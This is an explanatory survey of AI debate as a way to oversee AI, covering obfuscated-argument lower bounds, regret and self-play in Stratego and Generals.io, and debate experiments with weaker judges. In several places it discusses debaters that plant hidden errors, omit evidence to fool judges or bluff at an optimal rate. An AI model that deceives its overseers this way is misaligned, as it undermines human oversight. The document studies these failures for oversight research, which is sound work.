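In a mathematical proof with 99 steps, each step is a sensitive block on its own, so the sensitivity is 99. With three such levels, the sensitivity is $99^3$, the number of leaves in the full tree, so random checks save no work compared with checking every leaf.

Splitting the proof differently doesn't help. If Alice repeatedly splits it in half, the sensitivity is only 2 each time, well below a limit of 4. But a proof with a million steps needs 20 rounds of halving, and Bob's chance of reaching a single wrong step is $1/2^{20}$, about one in a million. A limit on fragility is useful only together with a limit on the number of rounds.

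The two answers to a question can differ greatly in sensitivity. Suppose the question is whether any of 99 studies found a serious side effect. If one did, Alice names it, Bob picks it, and the sensitivity is 1. If none did, Alice loses with either answer. An honest "no" is too fragile because she has to defend 99 answers that must all be right, and a false "yes" fails as soon as someone checks the study she names. In that case, the debate doesn't endorse any answer.

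### Do fragile arguments deserve to lose?

Li and colleagues think it is reasonable to reject fragile arguments when their parts rest on imprecise human judgment. Suppose a claim depends on whether most of 99 papers support it, and people misjudge 5% of the papers at random. If 50 papers really support the claim, a count of people's judgments gives the right majority less than 60% of the time. If 66 do, the count is almost always right. Rejecting an argument that rests on the narrow majority therefore loses little information.

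This defence is weaker when people can judge each part reliably. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano had already concluded that if debaters can't find errors, we can trust only arguments that are small or robust enough to verify with random checks. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument. Li and colleagues' lower bound makes the first claim precise, but nobody has measured how often important decisions lack such an argument.

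Alice needs only one sturdy argument to defend a true claim, even if other arguments for it are fragile. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover-estimator debate, Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have won by relying more on independent lines of evidence. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau suggested testing how often sturdy arguments exist by asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the proof. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence for such a question.

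Rejecting fragile arguments can also reward exaggeration. Suppose that 60 papers support the claim, the limit is 4, and people can judge each paper directly. If Alice honestly says 60, she loses at once because the sensitivity is 5.5. If she says 66, she passes the fragility check, and Bob finds one of her six false answers in only one of every 11 runs on average. Over 16 runs, enough to catch a false claim with 99% probability, Bob would catch her 78% of the time, but she would lose every time if she were honest. With these numbers, an honest Alice who relies on counting papers can't win if between 34 and 65 of them support the claim. Honesty is a dominant strategy only when the truth has an argument whose sensitivity is below the limit.

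Someone also has to check that the agreed rule suits the question. If Alice picks 99 favourable papers out of 300, or if journals publish mostly positive results, the claim may be false even if all her answers are correct. Li and colleagues require the rule to reject a split that doesn't settle the original claim, and they assume that people can easily verify this, but for a large literature it may be as hard as judging the papers.

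### Getting past the lower bound

For mathematics, the easiest way around the bound is to replace human judgment with computer-checkable proofs, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest. They hope that all important questions might divide into those that need such precision and those that rest on noisy evidence.

Some questions seem to belong to both groups. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract, which is acceptable only if every passage is correct, and people have to judge each passage. The contract is as fragile as a proof, but a proof checker can't verify it. Asking three people about each passage makes individual verdicts more reliable, but two wrong votes on one passage can still overturn the result. For a contract with 100 passages, asking three people instead of one raises the sensitivity from 100 to 150.

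A second approach drops the assumption that judgment is a black box. Chen and colleagues show that a single query is enough if the black box is a polynomial of low degree and the cheater has limited computing power. The low degree makes even a small lie easy to detect. For example, two different polynomials of degree 3 or less agree on at most three inputs, so if there are 101 possible inputs, a random check tells them apart at least 97% of the time. A standard conversion can put any database into this form, which might make it possible to verify claims about a fixed copy of the web.

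It is hard to see how to do the same for a person, because the conversion creates new inputs between the original ones, and people have no answer to a question that lies mathematically between two others. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind human judgment, though they leave open whether a weaker assumption about that judgment would help.

Bob's knowledge might also help. The lower bound assumes he knows nothing about a leaf until he queries it. But a mathematician can often tell that a lemma looks wrong before checking it, and a trained Bob might have similar instincts. Li and colleagues also mention exploiting Alice's limits, which the test questions proposed in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* might do. They don't have a protocol that gets past the bound this way.

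## Stratego and repeated debates: when no single fixed strategy is best

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, an honest Alice with a sturdy argument can win whatever Bob does, so she can use the same strategy every time. In many other games, such as matching pennies, good players have to choose at random, and self-play may never settle on the right probabilities. Programs have still become better than any human at two such games, Stratego and Generals.io. Debate may have the same difficulty, even when each debater can read everything the other says.

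### Going round in circles

Suppose a program for rock-paper-scissors starts by always playing rock, and each new version learns to beat the one before. The second version plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Every version beats its predecessor, but the program never gets any better. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play relies on an assumption that fails here, namely that a version that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones. The assumption often fails in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, such as poker and StarCraft. (KataGo's defeats show that it can fail in Go too.)

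Learning in smaller steps doesn't solve the problem. *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (2018) tracked simulated players who gradually shifted towards whichever moves were doing well. In rock-paper-scissors, their strategies kept circling the equilibrium, in which each move has probability 1/3, but the average of their strategies over time converged to it.

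Stratego players can't see what their opponent's pieces are, so they have to vary their play for the same reason poker players bluff. A player who attacks only with strong pieces reveals which ones are strong. But bluffing becomes less effective the more the opponent expects it, as one of the researchers explains in Zewe's *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026).

### Regret

*Regret* is how much more a player would have won over past rounds with the best single fixed strategy. If $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the two players' strategies in round $t$, the first player's regret after $T$ rounds is

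$$\max_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} x^{T}Ay_t \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t^{T}Ay_t ,$$

and dividing by the number of rounds gives the average regret.

For example, suppose your opponent plays rock five times, paper twice and scissors twice, and you break even. If you had always played paper, you would have won five rounds, drawn two and lost two, for a score of 3. Always playing rock would have scored 0, and always playing scissors would have scored -3. So your regret is 3, or 1/3 per round.

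If both players in a zero-sum game have an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$, their average strategies are within $2\varepsilon$ of equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain more than $2\varepsilon$ per round by changing strategy. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) credits this result to Freund and Schapire (1999), and the proof is short. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the average strategies and $u$ the first player's average payoff. A fixed strategy earns the same on average against all the opponent's past strategies as it does against $\bar y$. The limits on regret therefore give

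$$\max_x x^{T}A\bar y \;\le\; u+\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_y \bar x^{T}Ay \;\ge\; u-\varepsilon .$$

The first player can't get more than $u+\varepsilon$ against $\bar y$, and the second can't push the first player's payoff below $u-\varepsilon$ against $\bar x$. The value of the game lies between these limits, and so does the payoff when the players use $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. Since the limits are $2\varepsilon$ apart, neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching strategies.

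If two players cycle through rock, paper and scissors in the same order and at the same time, every round is a draw. Over a full cycle, no fixed move would have done better, so neither player has any regret, and both average strategies are the equilibrium. But each player is easy to beat at any moment. To play the average strategy, you would have to keep all the old versions of a player and pick one at random before each game.

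The result also holds approximately when payoffs are only nearly zero-sum. According to *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013), if the sum of the two players' payoffs differs from zero by at most $\delta$, the average strategies are still within $2(\varepsilon+\delta)$ of equilibrium.

### Stratego

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and at least one piece leaves the board. A player usually wins by capturing the enemy Flag. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements of the pieces, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. The methods that beat the best poker players require too much computation when this much information is hidden.

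*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program that reached the level of human experts through self-play, without any search. *Stratego Master* reports that DeepNash won 84% of its games against experts on the Gravon website and ranked third there in April 2022. In November 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, by Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, presented Ataraxos, the first program to play Stratego better than the best humans.

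Ataraxos also learns by self-play, with two limits that keep it from cycling through the same strategies. One penalises straying too far from random play, and the other restricts how much each update can change the strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who notices the opponent favouring rock would normally switch entirely to paper. The penalty discourages a complete switch, so the swings between moves shrink instead of repeating forever.

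But the penalty also changes which strategy is best. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a version of matching pennies in which Even wins 1 if both coins show heads, 2 if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, both players show heads two thirds of the time. A very strong penalty would make both show heads about half the time. Ataraxos therefore starts with a strong penalty and large updates, and reduces both during training. Sokota and colleagues found that reducing the penalty too quickly gave fast early progress but often made the program easy to exploit, while reducing it too slowly left it weak.

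### Searching without seeing the board

The lopsided pennies game also shows why search is difficult when information is hidden. Suppose Even assumes that Odd shows heads two thirds of the time, as Odd does in equilibrium. Heads then earns Even 2/3 on average, and tails earns $2\times\tfrac13=\tfrac23$ as well, so a search based on this assumption would find that always showing heads is as good as any other strategy. But if Even always showed heads, Odd could exploit this by always showing tails and paying nothing.

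Ataraxos limits this danger by letting the search change its strategy only a little. It chooses each move in four steps:

1. A *belief network*, trained on games in which the true positions were known, guesses what the opponent's hidden pieces might be. Ataraxos draws many possible arrangements this way.
2. For each possible move, Ataraxos plays the game forward from these arrangements, up to 40 moves ahead, using its trained network for both sides. It then averages the network's evaluations of the positions reached.
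3. It treats these averages as new training data and makes one more update to its strategy, for this decision only, with the same kinds of limits as in training.
4. It picks a move at random using the updated probabilities.

Kubicek and colleagues note that a single update limits both the harm and the good the search can do. They propose training for longer during the game while giving the opponent a hypothetical choice at the start of the search. The opponent can continue from the current position or stop and collect what they could have earned against the original strategy. Under the method's assumptions, an optimal solution to this modified game never makes the player more exploitable than before. In Battleship, a program using extra training during play won more than 80% of its games against one that didn't. Their safety proof doesn't fully cover the practical version, which estimates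 the payoff for stopping.

### Twenty games against the champion

Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Ataraxos won 15 of their 20 games, lost one and drew four. The match lasted three weeks, so Niemeijer had time between games to prepare and look for weaknesses. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he earned more money for wins and draws. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

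The main training run took a week on 16 H100 processors and used 163 million games. Training the whole system cost a few thousand dollars. The main run had about 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost and used about 1/30 as many games. Faster software helped, but the smaller number of games suggests that Ataraxos also learned more from each one.

The match is strong evidence that Ataraxos plays better than any human, but weaker evidence that it is close to equilibrium. Niemeijer had only 20 games to find a weakness, while the program that exposed KataGo's blind spot trained specifically to find one.

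### Generals.io

Generals.io is a faster game in which two players build armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base, called the general. They see only their own territory and the cells next to it, and both move every half second without knowing what the other will do.

Many earlier programs for large games trained against a collection of past versions or specialist opponents. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this was necessary. Their program, first described in June 2026, trained only against the current version of itself. It used no human games, and its only reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Policy gradient, a standard method, made moves more likely if they led to better results than expected and less likely if they led to worse ones.

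The program trained by self-play, with a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, much like the penalty in Ataraxos. Training began with the two generals close together, because an untrained program moving at random would almost never find a distant one.

After a week of training on four processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18 in games played up to 20 September 2026. The 189–67 score leaves almost no doubt that the program was the better player. The 32–18 score is weaker evidence, since a program equal to its opponent would do at least that well about 3% of the time. The program also ranked first in the official standings for ten weeks in a row.

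Straka and colleagues also averaged the network's weights during training. At each step $t$, they updated the average $\bar\theta_t$ from the current weights $\theta_t$:

$$\bar\theta_t = 0.999\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+0.001\,\theta_t .$$

This average mostly reflects the last thousand or so updates. After early training, it consistently beat the latest version, winning about 59% of their games on average. Straka and colleagues suggest that it retains strategies against opponents that the latest version no longer plays.

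That resembles the reason for averaging strategies in the regret theorem, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't generally give a network that plays each of their strategies half the time. The results also show only that one program could do without varied opponents in one game, although Straka and colleagues cite a study of smaller games in which well-tuned policy gradients did as well as more complicated methods.

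### Debates with sentences as moves

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats a debate as a repeated game in which each possible reply is a move. If a reply is $n$ bits long, there are $N=2^n$ moves. Even a reply of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of ordinary text, gives $2^{1000}$ moves. Standard methods for keeping regret low store a weight for every move, which is impossible with this many moves.

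A language model doesn't need such a list to find a good reply. Chen and colleagues model this ability as a *best-response oracle*, a black box that takes the opponent's past moves and returns the move that would have done best against all of them. They assume each answer takes one unit of time.

The obvious way to use the oracle is to play whatever it returns. When both players do this, the method is called *fictitious play*. George Brown proposed it in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved that year that the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that they can fail to converge in other games (*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, 2026).

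Robinson's result gives no guarantee to a player whose opponent uses a different method. In matching pennies, suppose Even always plays the best response to Odd's past choices. Odd can predict Even's next choice and show the other side, so Even loses a penny every round. Either always showing heads or always showing tails would have at least broken even, so Even's average regret is at least one penny per round.

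Hazan and Koren (2015) prove in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* that any method using the same exact oracle, however clever, needs a total running time of about $\sqrt N$ in the worst case to get average regret below ½, with payoffs between 0 and 1. With 1,000-bit replies, $\sqrt N$ is about $3\times10^{150}$. They also prove a similar limit for approximating the value of a zero-sum game. The proof uses games in which each answer from the oracle improves the player's position only slightly, so the player has to ask a huge number of times.

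Chen and colleagues describe this as a limit on regret, but Hazan and Koren's theorem is about running time. With payoffs between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed the number of rounds, so it couldn't reach $10^{150}$ in a game of a million rounds. A player with unlimited computing power could keep regret much lower by storing a weight for every move. Chen and colleagues' practical conclusion is still correct, because an exact oracle isn't enough to make learning fast in every large game.

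### Adding noise

Random noise can get around this limit. In a method called *Follow the Perturbed Leader*, the player adds a random bonus to the total each move would have earned so far, then plays the move with the highest sum. Chen and colleagues call an oracle that can do this a *smooth* oracle.

With two moves, 100 rounds and the recommended amount of noise, a move that is 2 points behind still has a 42% chance of being chosen, but one that is 50 points behind has less than a 1% chance. The opponent can't predict the player's choice when two moves are nearly equal, and the player rarely chooses a move that is clearly worse.

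This method keeps total regret to the order of

$$\sqrt{T\ln N},$$

so the average regret is about $\sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$. To bring it down to $\varepsilon$, a player needs about $(\ln N)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. For 1,000-bit replies and an average regret of 0.05, that is

$$\frac{1000\times\ln 2}{0.05^2}\approx 277{,}000$$

rounds, up to a constant factor. If both players do this, their average strategies are within 0.1 of equilibrium. Doubling the length of the replies only doubles the number of rounds, although it squares the number of possible replies.

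Kalai and Vempala had already proved this bound. Chen and colleagues add an algorithm that also keeps *internal* regret low. Internal regret is how much a player could have gained by replacing one move with another every time they used it. Keeping it low is mainly useful in games that aren't zero-sum, because low ordinary regret is enough to reach equilibrium in a zero-sum game.

The smooth oracle is a strong assumption because it has to find the best of $2^{1000}$ replies after each has received its own random bonus, and a language model can't do that exactly. The convergence result also assumes that payoffs stay the same every round, as if the debaters argued about one question 277,000 times. Training would normally use many different questions. A strategy would then have to specify a reply to each one, so there would be far more than $2^{1000}$ strategies.

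### An experiment with noisy debaters

Chen and colleagues tried a much simpler form of noise in real debates. They used 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, the reading test that Guan and Hou later used. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge, in December 2023 and January 2024. Only the debaters could see the passage. One argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Debates lasted up to five rounds, with a limit of 500 characters per reply.

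After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer. In one version of the experiment, the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points to the probabilities that the debaters saw. In another, the debaters chose their words with some randomness instead of always using the most likely next word. A third version combined the two.

The judge chose the correct answer more often in all three versions than in debates without noise, but the improvement was statistically significant only in the combined version ($p=0.045$, one-sided test). The judge was also less likely to leave a debate undecided in that version ($p=0.035$).

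These results are weak evidence that noise helps. With three versions to compare, a standard correction would require a $p$-value below about 0.017. The debaters also weren't learning to reduce their regret over many games. Each debate lasted at most five rounds, while the theory would require about a million rounds for replies of 500 characters, even with the smooth oracle. Random word choice might have helped just by making the debaters repeat themselves less.

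### Hidden information in a public debate

Irving and colleagues mention in a footnote that limited capacity can make a game of perfect information behave like one with hidden information. Debaters may therefore need to randomise even if both see every statement, which should otherwise make randomising unnecessary.

Suppose Alice plants an error in one of two subclaims and Bob can't tell which, as in an obfuscated argument. Choosing which subclaim to challenge is then like playing matching pennies. If Bob always challenges the first, Alice will learn to put the error in the second, so both do best by choosing at random.

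Private reasoning can have the same effect. A language model that works through its argument before speaking may notice a weakness that its opponent can't see. Kovařík and Carey also consider debaters who each know only some of the relevant facts, which they think is especially likely when a question depends on someone's preferences. If Alice knows that a diner hates noise and Bob doesn't know this, what she chooses not to mention gives Bob a clue, as a move in Stratego does.

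Hidden information can also make the judge's job harder. Heckett and Conitzer give a minimum-wage example in which the judge's rule is less reliable when the economists can't see each other's examples, and they prove that in general no rule can eliminate this difference.

This is a problem for the hope that optimal debaters will be honest. Good poker players sometimes bluff, and if a debate has a similar structure, the best strategy may include occasional lies. Better training would then produce a debater that lies at the optimal rate. To prevent this, the rules of the debate have to ensure that a debater gains nothing by being dishonest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count a protocol as successful only if *every* equilibrium leads Alice to answer almost all questions correctly.

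Even then, training has to get close enough to equilibrium. In the earlier prover-estimator example, Alice lost only about 0.025 per debate by being wrong on a tenth of the questions. Strategies within 0.1 of equilibrium could easily include that many wrong answers. To get within 0.025, both players would need an average regret of about 0.0125, which is a quarter of the earlier target and takes 16 times as many rounds. With 1,000-bit replies, the formula gives about 4.4 million rounds.

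Ataraxos and the Generals.io program could play a great many games because their simulators were fast and the rules determined the winner. A debate between language models takes much longer, and its judge can be wrong. The methods that reduce cycling are easier to apply to debate, since rewarding varied choices and averaging a network's weights take very little extra computation. They could help debaters stay able to answer dishonest arguments that no longer appear in training, but they wouldn't stop a judge from rewarding those arguments.

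## Short stories, code and logic puzzles: does debate help a weaker judge?

Researchers can test a debate's judge without first solving the game. They have two people or language models argue for different answers, let a less informed judge decide, and count how often the judge is right. In most of these experiments, the debaters don't learn from the verdicts. Debate has often helped judges who can't see the evidence, but results are mixed for judges who can. A 2026 study found large gains for some judges who saw everything, but its critic could agree with the answer, so the debate wasn't a zero-sum game.

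### Debates about short stories

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test, mainly its science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. People or models who have read the story stand in for a capable AI system, and a judge who hasn't read it stands in for the system's less capable supervisor.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for either the right answer to a question about a story or a tempting wrong one, and to support it with up to three quotes. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. Seeing the quotes made them more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't improve accuracy further.

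The writers had worked separately, so neither responded to the other's argument. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and gave a selected group of judges up to five minutes. The judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly with only the story and quotes, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

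In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with longer debates. Their debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could show the judge short verified quotes from the story. The judge couldn't see the rest of it but could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. They meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding answers people rate highly. If people can't tell true answers from false ones, this training may only teach the model to sound truthful.

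Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time, often by leaving out a passage that an opponent would have quoted. When judges got a debate wrong, the honest debater had often failed to use important evidence, which suggests that better debaters would help. But when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate did no better than consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended a right one (74%).

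In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made language models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having a model pick the most convincing. The judge was more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts. At each turn, a small Llama 3 model wrote two versions of a speech, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points over the training. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the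 story as before, while the trained consultants quoted 70% less.

| Experiment | Experts | Judge | Accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 54% | 76% |
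| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3, trained | Language model | 68% | 77% |

### Finding evidence or checking it?

Hiding the story from the judge makes an experiment easy to grade. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains that researchers can't directly measure whether debate gives people superhuman judgment, so they test whether it can raise a non-expert to the level of an expert. But a judge who hasn't read the story lacks information rather than ability, while a real supervisor might have all the relevant information and still not understand it.

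The judge in these experiments mainly needs to learn what happens in the story, and can do so from the verified quotes. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without these quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot and the judge couldn't tell. The debates are therefore closer to the game in which debaters reveal pixels of a handwritten digit than to an argument about a difficult proof.

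Most of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy came from giving the judge both sides' evidence, rather than from rebuttals. Arnesen and colleagues tested this with *double consultancy*, in which two consultants defend opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches and the judge reads both. Accuracy was 75%, compared with 77% for debate and 68% for ordinary consultancy. One-round debates, which left no room for rebuttals, also worked as well as two-round debates.

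*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used nine tasks. Three were reading tasks in which the judge could not see the article. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

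Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues consider this a weak comparison because the consultant is wrong half the time. Comparing debate with letting the judge answer alone is more informative. When the judges couldn't see the article, debate helped all but the weakest, but every judge did even better by reading the article instead.

On the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate slightly helped GPT-3.5. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant gain, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did better alone, but it was judging copies of itself, so there was no gap in ability between judge and debaters.

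Kenton and colleagues also tested a setup in which a model defends the answer it would have chosen itself. In consultancy, the judge was about as likely to believe the model when it was wrong as when it was right. Rewarding the model for convincing this judge would therefore reinforce its mistakes. In debate, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

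### A critic who may agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also let the judge see everything. Their format, *proposer-critic debate*, doesn't force either model to defend an answer it thinks is wrong:

1. The proposer solves a problem.
2. The critic reads the solution and says whether it agrees, and why.
3. The two models exchange arguments for two rounds.
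4. The judge decides whether the solution is correct.

In the consultancy version, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than the original consultancy, because the proposer defends its own answer.

Some of the problems came from a set of 976 competitive programming problems, where a solution is correct if it passes the tests. The others came from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. In all five pairings, the debaters could solve more of these problems than the judge. In the Gemini pairing, for example, the debater could solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone and the judge only 12.5%.

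Simply counting correct verdicts can be misleading here. If 60 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 60% of the time without having checked anything. Elasky and colleagues instead used *macro-F1*. Let $a$ be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, $b$ the wrong ones it accepts, $c$ the correct ones it rejects and $d$ the wrong ones it rejects. Then

$$\text{macro-F1}=\frac12\left(\frac{2a}{2a+b+c}+\frac{2d}{2d+b+c}\right).$$

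The first fraction measures how well the judge recognises correct solutions, and the second how well it recognises wrong ones. The judge who accepts everything scores $\tfrac12(0.75+0)=0.375$. A judge who catches 20 of the 40 wrong solutions and rejects 10 correct ones is right 70% of the time and scores 0.67.

The table gives the scores from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post that the same researchers rewrote in June.

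| Debater and judge | Problems | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
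| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate improved on consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and had no significant effect in the last two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, debate's advantage in the larger Qwen pairing was only 7.3 points, because consultancy worked better. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more reliable estimate, so they put the gains at 7 to 16 points.

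In these three pairings, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. A critic can point to an example grid that doesn't fit the proposer's rule, or to an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can check it. If the verdicts were used as rewards, accepting a wrong solution would teach the model to repeat the mistake.

Rebuttals added little to a single critique, which takes less computation than a full debate. In the three pairings that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues caution that rebuttals could still be useful in training, which they didn't test.

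### When does the critic help?

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution. The judge must also check what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

Two of the five pairings gained nothing from debate. In those two, the critic was about as good as the judge at classifying solutions, so it had little to add. Models were better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone is not enough for debate to help.

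The researchers tested the second condition by examining how judges reached their correct verdicts. In the three pairings that gained, the judge did its own checking in at least 91% of the debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 67% in consultancies to 53% in debates.

The evidence for the first condition is stronger than for the second. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, since critics make more mistakes on harder problems, but the researchers still suspect that the judge was mostly "rubber stamping". It appeared to check the solution in 98% of the debates reviewed, but a judge can write out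 a check that simply follows the critic's reasoning.

In the pairings that gained, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so using the critic's opinion directly would have worked about as well as using the judge's. That is fine if the critic is trustworthy, but debate is supposed to work when the critic can't be trusted.

With only five pairings, it is also hard to tell what causes the gains. Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained and failed in the other two, but those three also had the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues therefore call their explanation a hypothesis. They recommend measuring the critic and judge on problems with known answers before relying on debate.

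The June post added competition mathematics, for a total of eight pairings. Debate improved on consultancy in five of them, but one of the new gains only made up for a drop that consultancy had caused. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The proposer's arguments in consultancy lowered its score to 0.682, and debate brought it back to 0.746.

The critic and judge also came from the same model family in every pairing. One reader of the post pointed out that they might share blind spots, as KataGo and its training partner did.

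### Is it still debate?

Julian Michael raised two objections in the comments. One was a worry that macro-F1 might favour debate because it gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are balanced. If half of all solutions are correct and two judges guess at random, a judge who says "correct" half the time scores 0.50, while one who says it 90% of the time scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more likely to agree, which could lower their scores in the same way.

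The researchers calculated that this effect explains only about one point of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pairing on code. Ordinary accuracy also improved, by 10.8 points for the Gemini pairing, 10.9 for the Claude pairing and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pairing. These results largely answer the objection, though the larger Qwen pairing's gain in accuracy is only about half its 14-point gain.

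His other objection was that the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and not an adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that it isn't adversarial. The critic can agree with the proposer, and both can win or both can lose. The results therefore don't show what would happen if the critic had to win by persuading the judge that the proposer is wrong. A critic rewarded for that might invent convincing flaws in correct solutions.

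The researchers hope to train models as proposer and critic in two versions of the game, one zero-sum and one in which both can be penalized. In the second, the proposer and critic would receive opposite rewards when they disagree, nothing when they correctly agree, and a penalty when they agree on a wrong answer. The penalty is meant to discourage them from agreeing too easily, but only someone who knows the answer is wrong can impose it.

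### Letting the models settle their disagreement

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a weak judge shouldn't have to choose between two sophisticated arguments. In their method, two models that initially disagree try to find the truth together. In each round, both identify the *crux*, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each then keeps its answer or switches to the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds. The judge then reads the discussion and answers the question.

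Their main theorem is that if the judge is weak enough, this method is at least as accurate as debate. It depends on several assumptions:

- One of the two models starts with the right answer.
- The judge is less capable than at least one of the models. For a strict advantage over debate, it must be less capable than both.
- The judge nearly always accepts an answer that both models agree on. If they still disagree, it nearly always chooses one of their two answers, and a judge with no ability of its own chooses at random.
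- Both models are trying to find the truth, and their confidence is reasonably well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often they are right.

The reasoning is simple if we ignore the rare cases where the judge rejects both models' answers. Let $t$ be the probability that the models agree on the right answer, $f$ the probability that they agree on the wrong one, and $q$ the probability that the judge picks the right side of an unresolved disagreement. A debate never resolves the disagreement, so its accuracy is $q$. If $q$ is the same in both methods, the accuracy of disagreement resolution is

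$$t+(1-t-f)\,q ,$$

which is higher than $q$ exactly when

$$\frac{t}{t+f}>q .$$

The models should settle the question themselves if their agreements are right more often than the judge's choices. A judge who can only guess is right half the time ($q=\tfrac12$), so the models only need to agree on the truth more often than on a falsehood. If the judge is more accurate, a larger share of their agreements must be right.

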